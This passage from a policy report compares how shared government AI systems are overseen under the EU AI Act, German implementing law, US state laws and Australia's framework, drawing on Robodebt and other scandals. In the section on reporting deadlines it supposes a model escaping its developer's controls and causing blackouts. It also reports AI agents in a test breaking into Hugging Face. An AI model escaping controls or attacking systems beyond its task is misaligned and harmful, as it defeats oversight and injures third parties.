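| Dutch parliamentary committee | Any public body in the country | Yes | No | No |
| Australian royal commission | The federal bodies that ran Robodebt | Yes | No | No |

Division between levels of government does not seem to be the main cause of these failures, because schemes inside one government also lasted for years. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and its officials had legal advice against it before it began. The Dutch tax authority also kept its harsh rule for years without a second level of government to blame. In both cases the agency wanted to recover money, ordinary people had to prove their innocence, and officials did not act on an inconvenient legal opinion from one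 of the government's own lawyers.

Responsibility for Robodebt was split between departments. Lawyers in one department knew that the method was unlawful while another department ran the program, and officials could treat the law or the software as somebody else's business. But those departments answered to ministers in the same cabinet, whereas levels of government that share a system have no common superior. Robodebt suggests that having one is not enough, since a cabinet can be misled too.

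Split responsibility seems to matter more once somebody has admitted fault. When the Australian government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could stop the program, find everyone affected in its own records and refund them, without asking another government for a list or a share of the cost. Because the method was wrong in every case, the government did not have to reassess each person first. In Britain, the threshold, the software and the case files belong to different bodies, and two and a half years after the first test results nobody had published a list of people affected by false matches. Some of that difference comes from the kind of harm, because a wrongly claimed debt is recorded in a database and a wrongful police visit may not be recorded at all.

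Three countries are too few to measure any of this. Their failures are also well known because they were large and somebody investigated them. Such a comparison leaves out shared systems that went wrong without an inquiry, and these may include the cases where divided responsibility kept faults from being found.

The inquiries were most valuable for the documents they uncovered. The Robodebt claimants went back to court with the royal commission's evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original settlement, subject to the court's approval. Lawyers could use the evidence quickly because it all concerned one defendant. If a royal commission had found the 2014 advice in a state ministry and the faulty program in a federal one, the claimants would first have had to work out which government the evidence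 implicated.

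## AI laws with several levels of oversight

The bodies that investigated Robodebt and the British face searches worked under general laws that did not set out in advance what to do when software went wrong. Newer laws written for AI partly fill this gap by specifying who must report a fault and to whom, who can order a system stopped, and who can be fined. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed. The United States has no national equivalent, so several states have passed their own laws. Australia's governments have agreed on guidance rather than legislation.

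### Providers and the public bodies that use their systems

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps public bodies decide who gets benefits, and much of the AI used in schools, policing and border control.

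If the region in the invented housing allowance replaced its payday rule, which the Act probably doesn't cover, with a machine-learning model that scores claims by risk, the model would count as high-risk. The company selling it would be the provider, and the region and the town would be deployers. But if the region had the model built to order and ran it under its own name, the region could be the provider, and would then have to test the model, document it and report its faults.

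A region could also become the provider by substantially changing a model it had bought. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the company that first sold the model must then hand over technical documentation, describe known ways in which the system fails, and allow testing. The company is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A region that overlooked such a sentence in a contract could have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to carry them out.

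Article 26 requires the town to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's register of high-risk AI, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the town sees a risk, it must tell the others involved and suspend its use of the system, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). The town does not need the region's permission to suspend use, but its caseworkers may have no other way to process claims.

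A deployer must make sure that its input data are suitable, but only as far as it controls them. Neither the town nor the region controls the ministry's wage register, and the ministry does not use the model. If the model went wrong because the register leaves out pay periods, nobody would have a clear duty under Article 26 to add them.

### Assessing rights before use

Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and to companies that provide public services. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send this assessment to their market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current wording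 of the article.

A careful assessor at the region might think of people paid every four weeks before the model refused any of them. But a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. If the region's assessment covers only monthly salaries, 30 towns that reuse it will all miss people paid every four weeks.

The 2026 amendments make it easier for deployers to reuse relevant parts of the assessment they made under data protection law, and require the Commission's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. This spares small towns some repetition. It could also turn the exercise into form-filling, since an assessment of how an office protects wage data may provide little evidence of whether the model evaluates wages fairly.

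### Who reports a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrongly refused housing allowance would usually count only as a breach of fundamental rights law, for example if the model discriminated unlawfully, so a plain miscalculation might not count.

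For most high-risk systems, the reports travel upwards like this:

1. The town that notices the incident immediately tells the provider, and then the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it has to file the report itself.
2. The provider reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. It has 15 days from becoming aware of it, ten if somebody died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.
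3. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. These can include a product recall, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.
4. The authority notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

Meanwhile the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. These duties would help in cases like Marie Noon's in Michigan, where the public still does not know what caused the refusal.

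The procedure at least partly covers four of the five steps of incident response. It contains no general duty to review past decisions and find the other people the system harmed, so a provider could correct its model, satisfy the authority, and leave earlier refusals in place.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but published a draft almost eight weeks after that date. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks and accountability as aims of the reporting duty.

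### The AI Office and national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive power over two kinds of system. The first is AI built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the underlying model. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police or border authorities provide themselves.

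This power covers the company but not its public customers. If a town uses a claims assistant sold by the firm that trained the model, the AI Office supervises the firm and a national authority supervises the town. If the authority visits the town and concludes that the fault lies in the firm's software, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request through the country's official contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. The four-month limit does not apply when the firm itself reports a serious incident, because the seven-day rule then applies to the AI Office too.

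Firms send reports of that kind to the AI Office instead, and it must pass the information to the authority in the country where the firm or its legal representative is based. If a firm with an Irish representative harmed people in Portugal, the amended text would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority. The text does not mention the Portuguese authority, although the injured people and the office that used the system would be in Portugal. The AI Office can still consult Portugal, and it must notify the Portuguese authority before restricting a system on the Portuguese market.

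Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it less clear which responsibilities belong to the AI Office and which to national authorities, and that this could delay action. They also point out that many agents will not count as high-risk, so most of the duties above would not apply to them.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

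| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, schools and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had |

The 2030 date matters most for shared government systems. A region that starts using a risk model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to meet the requirements, unless someone significantly changes the design before then. The exemption applies to the type of system rather than to each copy, so a town that buys the same unchanged model in 2029 could benefit too. Because replacing a model usually counts as a significant change, the rule gives public bodies a slight incentive to keep old software.

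The incident-reporting article was not postponed with the others, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply.

### Who supervises a German city's AI

Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways, announced that it had become the country's market surveillance authority, its contact point and the place to send complaints. But it does not supervise AI run by the 16 states and their cities. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the law's text in the federal gazette, leaves that to authorities that each state chooses.

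If the housing allowance were German and the region were a state, the supervisors would be as follows.

| Body | Its part in the system | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Sells the risk model | The Bundesnetzagentur, or the EU's AI Office if the company also trained the underlying general-purpose model |
| State government | Holds the contract | An authority chosen by the state |
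| Town benefits office | Acts on the scores | An authority chosen by the state |
| Federal ministry | Pays, and keeps the wage register | Nobody for the register, though data protection law applies to it |

The care worker would not have to know which authority is responsible. She could complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which has to forward her complaint to the right authority and tell her which one it is. If she went to the wrong authority first, it would have to send the complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur. None of the earlier cases makes it this easy for a claimant to find out whom to ask, but forwarding a complaint doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

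The authorities have weaker tools against public bodies than against companies. An authority that finds a public body in breach must normally inform the office that supervises it and give that office a chance to comment before taking measures. The authority can skip this step in an emergency, but not if the body is a law enforcement agency. If it found a dangerous fault in a police system, it would still have to allow time for comments, though the deadline need only be reasonable and so could be short.

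Federal tax and customs bodies have more protection. The Bundesnetzagentur can act against AI that they use in tax matters only if the finance ministry agrees. If the two don't agree by a deadline, responsibility for the case passes to the finance ministry, which then judges its own subordinates. In the Dutch childcare scandal, a tax authority used a discriminatory model, and the ministers above it did not stop it.

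Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Germany decided not to fine them at all. A company there can be fined up to 50,000 euros for skipping a rights assessment, but a city can't be, although Article 27, which requires the assessment, is aimed mainly at public bodies. A fine on a city would move money between public budgets, as the Dutch tax authority's fine did, but it would give the city's treasurer a reason to ask whether anyone had done the assessment. Without fines, pressure has to come from orders, supervisors and elected councils.

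German industry and state governments both complained about the number of authorities. The KI Bundesverband represents AI companies, which would like to deal with one office. Its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) calls the issue the "16-Länder-Problem" (the 16-state problem) and gives the example of a start-up that builds a high-risk system for schools. Its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) calls the states' responsibilities fragmented. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber where state governments vote on federal laws, objected that the draft law encouraged duplicate structures for overseeing AI in regulated products. It wanted the federal government to take over this oversight, but the final law left it with the existing product authorities.

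Public bodies can also ask the Bundesnetzagentur whether a particular program counts as AI under the Act. This would help with borderline cases, such as rule-based software with a small statistical component. But the responsible federal or state ministry must first sign an agreement with the regulator and cover the cost, so a town can't submit a question on its own.

### American laws on advanced AI developers

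Congress has not passed a general AI law. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) explain in *United States* that presidential orders and budget-office memoranda on AI bind federal agencies, and that much of the remaining work falls to the states. Federal guidance can reach state and local offices indirectly, because the federal health department funds benefits that they administer and has published a plan for how AI should be used in those benefits.

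The best-known state laws regulate the few companies that train the most capable machine-learning models, but not the public bodies that use those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a model withdrawn.

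New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

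The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are set.

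| Arrangement | Who reports a fault, and to whom | Who can order a stop | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority or the AI Office | The same authority | For most breaches, up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's turnover |
| California | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | No official under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
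| New York | The developer, to the state | The law relies mainly on fines | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| White House Accord | Companies answer to auditors they hire | The company | No legal penalty |

The last column shows what companies pay to governments. Under these arrangements, none of that money goes to the injured person. In Europe, she would have to claim compensation under national law or the GDPR's joint liability rule. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to claim for harm caused by AI.

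### One incident and several deadlines

Suppose a large American developer sells an AI system that helps manage electricity supplies in California, New York and Germany. In March 2028 the underlying model escapes the company's controls and causes blackouts in which people are hurt. The company realises what has happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March. Its deadlines for reporting the incident would depend on the consequences.

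| Latest date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March | California, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (24 hours) |
| Wednesday 8 March | EU, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | New York (72 hours) |
| Thursday 16 March | EU, if somebody died (10 days) |
| Tuesday 21 March | California and the EU in other cases (15 days) |

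When an incident poses no imminent danger, New York's officials could learn of it 12 days before California's. California's law allows but does not require officials to pass a report to the federal government. It also exempts the reports from public records requests, so a city that bought the AI system involved might hear nothing from either state.

A short deadline gets a warning out while other users can still switch the system off. But after three days the company may know little about the cause, and the people writing the report may also be the ones repairing the system. The EU deals with this by accepting an incomplete first report and a full one later. Companies could avoid much of the duplicate reporting by sending every authority the same first report within the shortest deadline, but the laws define incidents differently, so a lawyer would still have to check each definition.

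### Federal override and California's lawsuit

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. After governors and state officials of both parties objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note that supporters soon returned to the idea, and a House subcommittee held a hearing that September on how state laws might hinder innovation.

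In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois have continued with theirs. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on how state governments buy and use AI. Even if such a law passed, a state could still set conditions for a benefits system like Michigan's.

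Without a federal statute, a federal override of state laws would remove the only reporting deadlines that exist. Supporters of an override do have a fair point about cost, because a company that operates nationally could face 50 sets of duties. California's law takes a middle course by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own. It also bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risks.

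A case in 2026 shows why a state might want to keep its powers. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, August 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026).

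New York, where Hugging Face has its head office, could not use the RAISE Act because it had not yet taken effect. California's reporting duty under SB 53 was in force, but it is debatable whether it covered the break-in. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A lawsuit is not limited to these definitions, but it begins after the damage, and California still has to prove its allegations.

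### Australia's agreement between governments

In June 2024, Australia's national, state and territory ministers for data and digital services agreed on the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. It describes how officials can apply the country's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, such as fairness and the ability to contest a decision. Among other things, it recommends that agencies name people accountable for a system, assess its risks before and during use, and include access to information in their contracts with suppliers.

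Each government applies the framework through its own policies. It is not a law, and no regulator can penalise a government that does not apply it. This let nine governments agree without giving up power, and an agency can adapt the framework to a small project more easily than it could a statute. A separate policy already requires national agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI and name an accountable official, who is similar to the named overseer that Thompson recommended. New South Wales also requires its agencies to assess their AI projects.

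The framework is weak when two governments share a system. If a state agency found a fault in a national department's model that it was using, the framework would help the two discuss it, but it sets no deadline for reporting the fault and gives nobody the power to settle a dispute. Better guidance would probably not have stopped Robodebt either, since officials already had legal advice against it.

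Evidence from other countries suggests that governments often don't carry out such commitments. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active. Fewer than one country in five required the government to disclose its own AI systems, and 28 had independent oversight bodies. These figures cover national policies and don't compare binding with voluntary rules, so they can't show whether Australia would do better with a law.

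Binding rules can also remain unused. A foreword to the index credits the EU AI Act with about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained since the first edition. The researchers finished collecting data in September 2025, ten months before the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

### Does overlapping supervision help?

Two authorities with power over the same system may catch more faults than one would. Federal auditors in the United States, for example, found that the Medicaid agency had missed faults in the states' systems. A second authority can also act when the first is unwilling, as California did against OpenAI.

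The opposing worry is that each authority relaxes because the other exists. Suppose a single inspector has a 30% chance of finding a fault. Two inspectors who worked independently and just as hard would find it 51% of the time. But if each relied on the other and was only half as likely to find the fault, they would find it 28% of the time, less often than one inspector working alone. A second inspector therefore helps only if having one doesn't reduce the first's effort too much.

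There is little direct evidence that this relaxation happens with AI. Britain's overseers of police face searches missed the software's bias because nobody had told them about the test results, not because they assumed somebody else was watching. Sharing the results would have solved the problem without removing any regulator.

EU lawmakers have mostly treated overlapping oversight as a burden. In the 2026 amendments, they ask authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretation and enforcement, drawing on experience in other regulated fields. Manufacturers of medical devices already have to report injuries to health authorities under the rules for those devices, so the only additional reports the AI Act requires from them are of breaches of fundamental rights. Lawmakers also moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into the law on machines, because the two sets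 of rules might have overlapped. This approach is reasonable for a factory robot, since the same engineers can check its brakes and its software. A model used in benefits decisions is harder to compare with a machine, because whether it harms people depends on how thousands of caseworkers use its scores.

Without overlap, a fault can go unaddressed because two authorities each correctly consider it the other's job. For example, the AI Office cannot supervise a town, and the authority that supervises the town cannot order the AI company to change its software. In such cases, the ability to exchange information matters more than the number of authorities. German authorities may share even trade secrets with each other where this is strictly necessary for their work. The preamble to the EU amendments is stricter about large online platforms, and allows information collected under the platform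 law to be used to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. An official could therefore know of a fault but need the company's permission to use that knowledge. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, have a clearer right to information. They can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the public body if necessary.

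Germany will be one of the first countries to examine how its arrangement works. Its law requires the government to review the structure within 18 months, by late January 2028, less than two months after the main high-risk duties begin. By then the government can assess whether the offices are staffed and whether the complaints system forwards complaints to the right office, but it can hardly tell whether anyone has caught a faulty benefits model. A second review is due by July 2029, a year before public bodies must make their older systems comply.
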